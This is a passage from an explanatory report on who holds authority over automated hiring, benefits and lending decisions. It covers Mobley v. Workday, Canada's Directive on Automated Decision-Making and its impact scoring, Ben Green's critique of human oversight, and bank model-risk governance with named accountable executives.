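| July 2024 | Claims that Workday acted as employers' agent | Whether employers really delegated screening to it |
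| May 2025 | Notice to other applicants aged 40 or over, who could join the age claim | Whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law | Whether Workday broke that law |

Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for the May 2025 ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). He had to allege a common policy, and the judge accepted the use of Workday's recommendation system as one. The group may include millions of people.

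### Workday's defence

Workday says that its customers, not Workday, control hiring. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday also opposed treating the applicants as one group, arguing that the group would contain millions of dissimilar workers and innumerable employers. The same software could have very different effects if one employer automatically rejects people based on its recommendations and another ignores the recommendations.

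A claim against a supplier can nevertheless reveal a pattern that no single employer could detect. Suppose 100 employers use the same tool, and each has 40 applicants under the age of 40 and 40 older ones. At each employer, 12 of the younger applicants and 8 of the older ones pass. The older applicants pass at two-thirds the rate of the younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.67, but in a group this small chance could easily explain the difference. Across all 100 employers, 1,200 of 4,000 younger applicants and 800 of 4,000 older ones pass, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. The court would still need to know whether the tool or the employers' own requirements caused it.

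According to HR Dive, Workday also argues that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers California, have taken that view. A California district court disagreed in 2017, but Workday contends that this decision cannot stand after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright*, which told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked to file a brief against Workday's position. If Workday's argument succeeded on appeal, older applicants could lose the disparate impact claim even if the software had disadvantaged them.

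The dispute in June 2026 was over whether California's discrimination law covered Workday's screening of people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. Workday argued that it did not. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Lin let the claims continue because the alleged discrimination could have taken place at Workday's California headquarters. By then, more than three years after Mobley sued, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

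### Whether a person decided, and whether a supplier can answer for the result

European judges had to decide whether a person made the decision. The American case is about whether a supplier can answer for discriminatory results. Three invented employers, all using a bought score to reject applicants, show how the answers can differ:

| What happens | Article 22 | A claim like Mobley's |
|---|---|---|
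| Staff reject nearly every low scorer unread, and all age groups fare equally well | Probably applies | No age disparity to claim |
| Staff read every file and often depart from the score, but it still lowers older applicants' chances | Probably does not apply | Possible against the employer, and against the supplier if it acted as an agent |
| Staff reject nearly every low scorer unread, and older applicants fare worse | Probably applies | Possible against both |

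In the second row, real human involvement takes the employer outside Article 22 but does not remove the disparity, so European applicants could still bring a claim under equality law. In the first row, an American applicant whose score was simply wrong would have no disparate-impact claim, while a European applicant could ask for an explanation and contest the decision.

Under both legal systems, suppliers have a reason to describe their products as mere advice, but that description will not protect them if buyers follow the advice almost every time. Buyers also take a risk if they say the software decided, because that would help show that the decision was automated and would not excuse a discriminatory result.

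### Powers a buyer should keep by contract

A buyer can lose control of its decisions through the purchase contract, before any employee sees a score. The contract should let the buyer set and change cut-offs, and require the supplier to give notice before updating the model. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who score below 600, and 200 of every 1,000 fall below that line. If an update lowers scores, 320 might fall below it. Refusals would rise by 60 per cent although nobody at the bank had decided to tighten lending.

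Staff also need to see the main reasons for each score, in a form they can check against the file and pass on to the applicant. The contract should require the supplier to help answer requests for an explanation within the legal deadline. A clause that protects all the supplier's methods as trade secrets would leave the buyer in the same position as the lender in the SCHUFA case, which generally could not have explained the score. Banks already face a related difficulty when they must check models they have bought.

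A written right to depart from a score is useful only if the software lets people use it. If the system sends rejections automatically at 2 a.m., a manager who arrives at nine can't review them before they go out. The buyer should be able to hold rejections until someone has reviewed them, and to change an outcome without the supplier's consent or an extra fee.

Records should show the score, the version of the model, the cut-off in force, the final decision and who made it. The buyer also needs data for comparing results between groups, where the law permits collecting it. An employer with only 80 applicants should ask for the supplier's results across similar jobs at other clients, since its own sample may be too small to reveal a problem. The buyer's rights to this information need to outlast the contract, because someone may bring a claim after the buyer has changed suppliers.

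Finally, the buyer should be able to stop using the tool immediately and without paying a penalty, either for all decisions or only for the jobs or branches where the buyer has found a fault. That right will be hard to use if the buyer has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand.

A supplier's promise to cover legal costs is useful but does not replace any of these powers, because it pays for a wrong decision without helping anyone prevent it. Contractual rights also do not show who makes the decisions in practice. A bank that has all these rights but refuses almost everyone with a low score still draws strongly on that score.

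## Canada's directive on automated decisions in government

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive requires a person to make the final decision when the likely effects are serious. Federal departments must test every tool it covers for bias, however minor the effects. They must also reserve the right to test a supplier's tool, which private buyers have to negotiate for.

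The directive covers "administrative decisions", which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting someone to Canada and appointing a public servant. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 institutions and includes tools that only show an officer a score, summary or recommendation. Departments therefore cannot avoid the directive by giving a score little weight, as employers can in New York City. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, or software that only applies a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age of 18.

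### How a questionnaire sets the level

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a tool and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version.

Answers to the risk questions give a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about the data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the effects on people up to 52. The remaining risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover whom the department consulted and how it protects data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

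A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 or more) may take 15 per cent off its raw score. The result, as a share of 169, determines the level:

**score percentage = (raw score, or 0.85 × raw score with strong mitigation) ÷ 169 × 100**

Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100.

In a hypothetical example, a department plans to use software that recommends whether to grant disability benefits. The software uses health records, and a wrong refusal could leave someone short of money for years. The department's answers score 13 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 32 for impact and 28 for data. The raw score is 96, or 57 per cent. The department's 58 mitigation points don't reduce this score, so the software is in Level III and a benefits officer must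 make each final decision.

If the department consults more people and raises its mitigation score to 62, its impact score falls to 81.6, or 48 per cent. This moves the software to Level II, where it may refuse applicants without an officer's involvement. Any raw score from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II this way. Rewarding careful preparation is reasonable, but wider consultation does not necessarily make the software better at recognising who qualifies.

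The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. On risk questions, this means scoring an unknown risk as a low one. If the benefits department could not answer questions worth 12 points, its raw score would be 84, just under 50 per cent, and the software would fall into Level II without any extra mitigation. The department can correct this in the second assessment if it has found the answers by then.

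### What each level requires

The table shows the main differences between levels in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the current assessment tool, peer review and human involvement still depend on the level.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
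| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or a journal publication | At least one expert, or a journal publication | At least two experts, or a journal publication |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal | Individual, with any refusal |

At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. It only has to offer existing routes for challenging decisions, so this does not create a new right of appeal. From Level II upwards, the department must also study how the system may affect people according to gender and other characteristics.

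The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes only in general terms, as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the previous November, gives a more specific idea of what officials wanted:

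| Subject | 2023 version | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at Levels I and II | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| Human role at Levels I and II | Not required | Staff check quality and can override the software |
| Human role at Levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision | The human also reviews the output for accuracy and appropriateness |
| Overrides | No specific duty to record them | Record them, and use them to find and correct problems |
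| Explanation of a refusal | Main reasons for the decision | Also how officers used the software's output |

The government's summary does not confirm that every proposal was adopted. At least one seems to have been, because the draft added a duty for departments to approve their assessments, and the current assessment tool includes an instruction to "review, approve and update" them. The proposed record of overrides would be particularly useful because it could show that officers in one office kept correcting the same fault.

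### Authority over the rule and over each case

The Treasury Board has the broadest authority over the rule, because it decides which levels need a human decision-maker. Within a department, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment and the bias tests. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system. A department that wants an exception needs the agreement of the assistant deputy minister and its chief information officer, and must then apply to a government-wide review board.

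An official with power under the relevant law has authority over the case. At Levels III and IV, that official or an authorised colleague has to make the final decision. At Levels I and II, the software may determine the outcome alone, so whoever configured it largely controls individual cases unless someone overrides the result or the applicant challenges it.

The assistant deputy minister can therefore influence both kinds of authority through the questionnaire. In the benefits example, four more mitigation points moved the software to Level II, which removed the officer from each case and, under the 2023 version, the need for the deputy head's approval. Publishing the assessment lets outsiders question such a change, but only if they can follow how the answers produced the score.

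A system can pass the bias checks and still breach the human-decision rule. Suppose the benefits software is still at Level III. The department tests it before launch, finds no unjustified differences between groups, and checks the outcomes every month. But to clear a backlog, the department lets the software send out refusals overnight without a human making the final decision. Each of those refusals breaches the directive, even if the applicant did not qualify.

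Conversely, another department might have an officer read every file and write reasons before making a decision, but never test the model for bias before launch. The officers make the decisions, but the department has breached its testing duty. It would still be in breach if its decisions later proved equally accurate for every group, because the duty is to test before launch.

Neither duty is very demanding in the 2023 wording. The directive sets no maximum disparity, so a department that found a disparity would have to look to human rights law to decide whether it was acceptable. The human-decision rule sets no minimum review time, so a department could claim that a human made every final decision even if officers confirmed the recommendations without reading them. The draft's requirement to review outputs for accuracy would make that claim harder to defend.

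### What the AI register leaves out

In November 2025, the government released its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry includes details such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results.

Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, to make government more efficient. Internal systems can still affect the public. For example, a tool that summarises an immigration file for an officer could influence whether the applicant enters Canada. The directive would cover such a tool, and it also protects federal employees when a department uses software to make decisions about them.

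The researchers coded the register's descriptions for human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making to see how it represented human decisions. They concluded that the register described the technology in some detail but obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate it. In their view, this makes AI look like a reliable tool instead of part of a decision that someone might contest.

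The criticism is fair when applied to the register. An entry saying that a system "supports officers" doesn't show whether officers read the file first, need permission to disagree, or ever do disagree. However, the researchers studied only descriptions and did not observe staff using the systems. Officers may have the power to override a system even if its entry doesn't mention overrides.

The register also cannot show how many departments comply with the directive, because it includes systems that play no part in administrative decisions and so do not need an impact assessment. An investigator would first have to identify the systems that do play a part, then check whether each has a published assessment, a peer review if its level requires one, and the right approval. The 2024 draft proposed that the Secretariat monitor implementation and publish an annual summary of departments' reports,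 which would make these checks easier.

Even if departments published their documents, the rule that humans make the decisions would remain largely untested. A department can prove that an expert reviewed its model by publishing the review, but it would need to run an authority test to prove that its officers make the decisions.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, although evidence suggests that people often cannot. They may follow bad advice, reject good advice, or introduce their own biases. An agency that adds a human reviewer may then feel safe using a tool it should not have bought, and blame the reviewer when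 the tool causes harm.

The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment supports part of this argument, but the Allegheny County records are more encouraging, so it would be misleading to generalise that people can or cannot oversee algorithms. EDPS (2026) similarly advises that how well oversight works depends on how an organisation designs and carries it out.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would be able to review both justifications, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the tool.

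Canada's directive partly achieves this. Departments explain in the assessment why they want to automate, and experts review systems at the higher levels before launch. But a department with a Level III system can name an officer to make the final decisions and get the deputy head's approval without showing that the officer can recognise a wrong recommendation.

For the benefits software, Green's approach might begin by comparing decisions made with and without it. If officers working alone wrongly refused 8 per cent of eligible applicants, and those using the software wrongly refused 5 per cent, that would help to justify the tool. The department would then test the officers separately with planted errors. If they corrected only 1 in 10, the department could not honestly present them as a safeguard, even though the software had reduced errors overall.

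This approach requires officers to spend time on trials, and a strict demand for proof could delay a tool that would prevent many wrongful refusals. Requiring democratic approval would be excessive for software that sorts routine permit applications. An agency could limit the full procedure to decisions with serious effects, as Canada already does with its human-decision rule. The EDPS likewise recommends more formal and reliable oversight for high-risk processing and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere.

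### Why the law may still require an official

An agency could not always let software decide, even if it made fewer mistakes than people. The 2023 version of the directive defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers conferred by an Act of Parliament or a prerogative order. Administrative law in Canada, Australia and other common-law countries generally bars officials from passing a statutory power to someone else unless the law allows it. Courts accept that civil servants will exercise many of a minister's powers, because no minister could read every benefit application. That allowance does not extend to software, though a legislature can authorise its use.

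Officials who have discretion must use it. If a law requires an officer to consider each applicant's circumstances, an officer who refuses everyone with a low score might be acting unlawfully, even if she signs every refusal letter. This gives agencies a reason to ensure that the person with formal authority also has real authority over the case.

The directive does not replace these rules. It allows Level II software to decide alone, but the department still needs a legal power to use it that way. The assessment includes a question about whether the project requires new legal authority, and departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage.

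Australian guidance focuses more on the person who holds the statutory power. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* advises agencies to design AI around the scope of the decision-maker's discretion and any matters the law requires her to consider. It suggests agencies ask whether she can override the AI, for example when biased data have affected its output, and what information she needs to oversee it. Agencies should also consider what records to keep of her reasoning when a decision requires judgement.

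Unlike Canada's directive, the Australian guidance does not use a risk score to decide when a person must take part. That suits a statute that gives a named official discretion over even minor decisions. However, the guidance mostly lists matters for agencies to consider, whereas Canada requires specific reviews and approvals. An Australian agency could nominally follow the guidance without anyone checking its model for bias before launch.

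The practical arguments for human oversight also apply to officials, who can consider unusual circumstances and answer for the result. But if tests show that officials miss most of a tool's errors, the agency should change how they work or stop using the tool. It can let the software decide instead only if the law permits that.

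## Named executives and independent model checks in banks

Bank regulators pay more attention than Canada's directive does to the people who build, check and approve a model. UK regulators also expect certain banks to name an executive who is accountable for the whole process. Bank regulators' guidance covers authority over the rule in more detail than most laws on AI-assisted decisions do, but it is weaker on the cut-offs that determine whether a score leads to a loan or a refusal.

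### A credit model's path through a bank

Suppose a bank's personal-loans division wants a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay. The head of the division becomes the model's owner, and developers build it. Validators who took no part in the work look for its weaknesses, and a committee decides whether the bank may use it. Software then decides most applications, and staff called underwriters decide the rest.

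The table combines two regulatory texts. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, and American regulators have since replaced it. The British Prudential Regulation Authority published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. Neither text sets an underwriter's powers, so the underwriter's row assumes an ordinary lending policy.

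| Role | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Propose the model, monitor it and seek changes | Needs validation and approval before using it |
| Developer | Choose the data and method, within the bank's standards | Cannot be the only judge of the model |
| Validator | Recommend approval, changes or refusal, and take concerns to the board | Does not give final approval in the UK |
| Approving committee | Approve or refuse the model, or set conditions | Must see that the bank makes the fixes validators recommend |
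| Risk-control staff | Restrict a model's use, or temporarily excuse it from normal validation | Exceptions need deadlines or limits on use |
| Underwriter | Approve or refuse the applications she receives | Cannot change the model or its cut-offs |
| Internal auditor | Test whether the others do their jobs, and report to the board | Cannot stop a model herself |
| Accountable executive | Assign roles, provide resources and order fixes | Does not relieve owners, developers and users of their own duties |

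Neither text says who should set the cut-offs. In this example, the model's owner proposes them and the committee approves them.

### How two cut-offs settle 85 per cent of applications

The bank receives 10,000 applications a month. Software approves the 6,000 that score 700 or more, declines the 2,500 that score below 550, and refers the other 1,500 to underwriters. The people who set the cut-offs therefore decide 85 per cent of the outcomes, and they also determine which applications the underwriters see.

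An auditor who reviewed only the underwriters' files could find careful reasoning in every one and still miss most of the authority in the process. She could miss most of a disparity too, as these invented figures for two groups of 5,000 applicants show:

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Declined automatically | 900 | 1,600 |
| Referred to underwriters | 600 | 900 |
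| Approved by underwriters | 300 | 450 |
| All approvals | 3,800 (76%) | 2,950 (59%) |

The underwriters approve half of each group's referrals, an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio across all applications is 0.78. They cannot close that gap themselves, because even if they approved all 900 people referred from group B and refused all 600 from group A, group A would still have 3,500 approvals to group B's 3,400. Only someone who can change the model or the cut-offs can close it.

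A bank's validators may never examine those cut-offs. Current American guidance excludes rule-based processes with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory. "Decline everyone below 550" looks like such a rule, although a bank that chose 550 by studying default rates would struggle to argue that it had no statistical basis. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider applying its model principles to rules that are complex and matter to business decisions. A single cut-off matters a great deal but is not complex, so it might need only the documented management controls that the regulator expects for simpler methods.

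It makes sense to treat a new cut-off as a change to the model. Before the change takes effect, the owner would have to show the committee how many applicants it affects, and in which groups.

### Effective challenge

The US Federal Reserve and OCC built their 2011 guidance around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to make appropriate changes. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

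A developer who has spent a year on a credit model has reasons to defend it, and so does a manager whose bonus depends on its launch. Validators should therefore be independent, with no stake in whether the bank approves the model. They also need to understand statistics and lending. Someone who knows only the mathematics might confirm that the model fits its data without noticing that the data come entirely from years of low unemployment.

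Validators need influence for their criticism to lead to changes. The 2011 guidance gave them explicit authority to challenge developers and report problems to more senior staff. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use or allow it only under tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject the model if they could not be.

The regulators suggested that past cases in which validation changed a model or its use could demonstrate validators' influence. This is close to a test of their authority. A bank could go further by giving validators a model with a known fault to see whether they find it and get it fixed.

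Lending managers also question models, but less reliably. The 2011 guidance warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A manager with a sales target will soon complain about a model that rejects good customers, but may say nothing about one that approves too many risky borrowers.

In the UK, validators make recommendations and a separate approval authority decides. This gives validators less power to block a model, but also less reason to defend it at the next review, since they did not approve it. The Prudential Regulation Authority partly compensates for the lack of a veto by expecting validators to have access to the board.

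Underwriters' overrides can help validators check a model. The 2011 guidance told banks to record why staff departed from a model and to track how those decisions turned out. Suppose underwriters approve 200 self-employed applicants for whom the model predicted a 12 per cent default rate, and only 4 per cent default. The underwriters may have picked the safest applicants from a larger group, but the model may also overstate the risk of lending to self-employed people. If so, it also overstated the risk for the self-employed applicants it declined automatically, whom no underwriter reviewed.

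Validation is harder when the bank has bought the model. The supplier may withhold the code, a problem that also arose in the SCHUFA judgment. The bank may then have to test the model by varying the inputs and comparing its scores with another model's. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to validate their own use of a supplier's model and monitor it against their own results. Boards and senior managers remain responsible for the risk.

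### What applies in the United States in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

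The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and the people who carry it out still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. But it omits the earlier statement that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use, as well as the instruction to analyse overrides. Well-run banks will probably keep both practices, but their validators can no longer cite the guidance for either in an argument with a powerful lending division.

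The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. They cover the bank's statistical default model but not a language model that summarises applicants' bank statements for underwriters, even though a bad summary could lead an underwriter to refuse someone a loan. Banks must decide for themselves how to control such tools. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

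### When a validated model shows a disparity

A model can predict repayment well and still produce very different approval rates for different groups. Banks therefore need a fair-lending review as well as validation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, and a good validation report is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

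The 2026 American guidance does not mention fair lending, and it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lending disparity that costs the bank nothing could fall outside that definition. The Prudential Regulation Authority's wider definition includes breaking the law and damaging the bank's reputation. The regulator also expects developers to ensure that their data contain no inappropriate bias, but that check could still miss a disparity that arises from accurate data.

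In the example, the model passes validation, and fair-lending staff then report the ratio of 0.78. The four-fifths threshold comes from hiring guidelines, so it does not determine whether the lending is lawful. The developers offer an alternative model that narrows the gap but is expected to add $300,000 a year in defaults.

Validators can advise on whether both models predict well enough. Fair-lending staff and lawyers can advise on whether the disparity is justified and whether the law requires the alternative. Executive Order 14281, which opposes disparate-impact liability, has made the legal question less certain in the United States. The model's owner has a conflict of interest, because the extra defaults would count against her division. Neither country's model guidance specifies who should choose between the models.

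The approving committee is probably best placed to decide, since it has authority over the rule and can hear from everyone involved. But if the model stays in use while the committee deliberates, the model's owner benefits from delay. So fair-lending staff should be able to suspend the model, or at least its automatic declines, and take a disagreement to the accountable executive.

### The UK's named executive

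The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis damaged confidence in regulation. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a government consultation response, explains that the regime was meant to protect consumers and make firms safer by holding individuals accountable. Regulators can penalise a senior manager if her firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

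Since 17 May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected one or more senior managers to have overall responsibility for managing model risk at each bank that has permission to calculate its capital requirements with its own models. The bank should choose the most senior person responsible for the risks from its models and record the duty in that person's statement of responsibilities. The duty may include ensuring independent validation, providing enough staff and acting promptly on problems. In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) stated that these expectations are not conditions for getting permission to use internal models.

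What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when a senior manager relies on AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that past enforcement cases mostly predate AI, although cases about new IT systems offer some guidance. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' treatment of customers, to explain by the end of 2026 how individual accountability applies to AI. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a review for the FCA left the regime unchanged, and a publication on good and poor practice should follow later in the year.

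Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The proposal gives oversight of AI risk to boards and senior management. Unlike the American guidance, it covers generative AI and AI agents.

The best argument for naming one executive is that she cannot blame a committee. When eight people approve a cut-off, each can say that the others seemed satisfied. An executive who knows that a regulator will question her personally has a reason to ask who checked the cut-off, and to demand more validators if nobody did. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects individual accountability to improve senior managers' engagement, which is plausible, but it offers no measurements to support this.

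However, one executive cannot understand every model in a large bank, and colleagues may take less care once she is named as responsible. The British principles address this by keeping model owners, developers and users responsible for their own work. A more serious danger is that the bank names an executive who cannot control the lending division and would therefore answer for decisions that others make.

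### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how the person protects a technological system by taking the blame when they had little control over it. An underwriter could play this role in a lending scandal, since her name is on the files and nobody's is on the cut-offs.

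Experiments on lending suggest that people may even accept such blame willingly. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing loan applications. One member was the participant or, in some versions, a human employee. The other was either an AI system or a human colleague, and the story did not show which member had caused the error. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member.

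| Error, and whose responsibility participants rated | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, own (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Wrong file numbers, another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay, own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending, another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminatory lending, own (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

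The human's share of the responsibility was always higher with an AI partner. It also rose by 13 or 14 points (the paper gives both figures) when the team had falsified clients' financial information. But in the first study, participants paired with an AI gave themselves slightly less than half.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning that people see the AI as constrained and the human as free to choose. In the second study, autonomy ratings statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. Participants gave those ratings in the same survey, after dividing the responsibility, so they may partly have been justifying their earlier answer.

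The studies were not preregistered, and the participants were imagining a job, so no one could lose a licence or a bonus. More importantly for a bank, the slider let participants divide responsibility between only two parties, so they could not assign any to the developers, the committee or the executive who had paired a person with the software. The results show how people divide blame within a team, but not whether they would still blame the employee if they knew who had set the cut-offs.

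So the level at which a bank names someone matters. Naming an executive with authority over the rule can shift attention from the underwriter to the people who settled the 8,500 automatic outcomes, while naming the underwriter as the "human in the loop" does the reverse.

### How records change what a bank oversees

Records would help an investigator assign responsibility more accurately, but keeping them can change the work they describe. Philip Agre wrote in the 1990s about how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In his account, an organisation breaks an activity into units, defines how they fit together, gets staff to work that way, installs tools to record it, and then analyses the results. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same thing happens when organisations keep records to account for their algorithms.

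A survey of 100 practitioners found that record-keeping was widespread. It also found tensions between what organisations wanted for internal purposes and what outsiders required, and evidence that employees resisted some of the practices. Such records can put staff under closer surveillance.

Suppose an underwriter at the bank must choose one of six codes whenever she overrides the model. The code "additional income verified" is easy to defend, but there is no code for finding the applicant's explanation convincing. She may begin to look for cases that fit the codes and let the model's decision stand in the others. The bank's reports would then show well-documented overrides, and nobody would see the ones she decided not to make.

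The quantity of records can also mislead an auditor. Underwriters create 1,500 files a month, while the committee may record a new cut-off in two lines of minutes. An auditor who samples the most plentiful records will spend her time on the underwriters' files. A useful record of the cut-off would include the alternatives the committee considered, the expected effect on each group, and any objections from validators.

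### What the named executive needs

The accountable executive first needs figures for the system's automatic approvals, automatic declines and referrals, broken down by group as well as in total. She should also see recent changes to cut-offs and problems that validators have reported but nobody has fixed. Validators should be able to send her their findings directly, because a model owner who edits the report can decide what she knows.

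The named executive also needs money to act on what validators find. Suppose they discover that the model gives wrongly low scores to people who have recently changed jobs, and she wants underwriters to review every application the software would decline. At 20 minutes each, the usual 1,500 referrals take 500 hours a month. Reviewing another 2,500 applications would add 833 hours, which is the work of about six more underwriters at 140 hours each. If she cannot hire or borrow them, she must choose between leaving the faulty declines in place and making thousands of people wait.

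Finally, she must be able to stop the declines without waiting for the next committee meeting or the lending division's consent. The software should let her suspend them while sound approvals continue. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks in 2011 to have contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable, and a bank could use similar plans when it has to switch off its own model. It can test the plans by suspending automatic declines for one working day. With about 20 working days in a month, that would send roughly 125 extra files to the underwriters, and the bank would learn how long the switch took and whether anyone was free to read the files.
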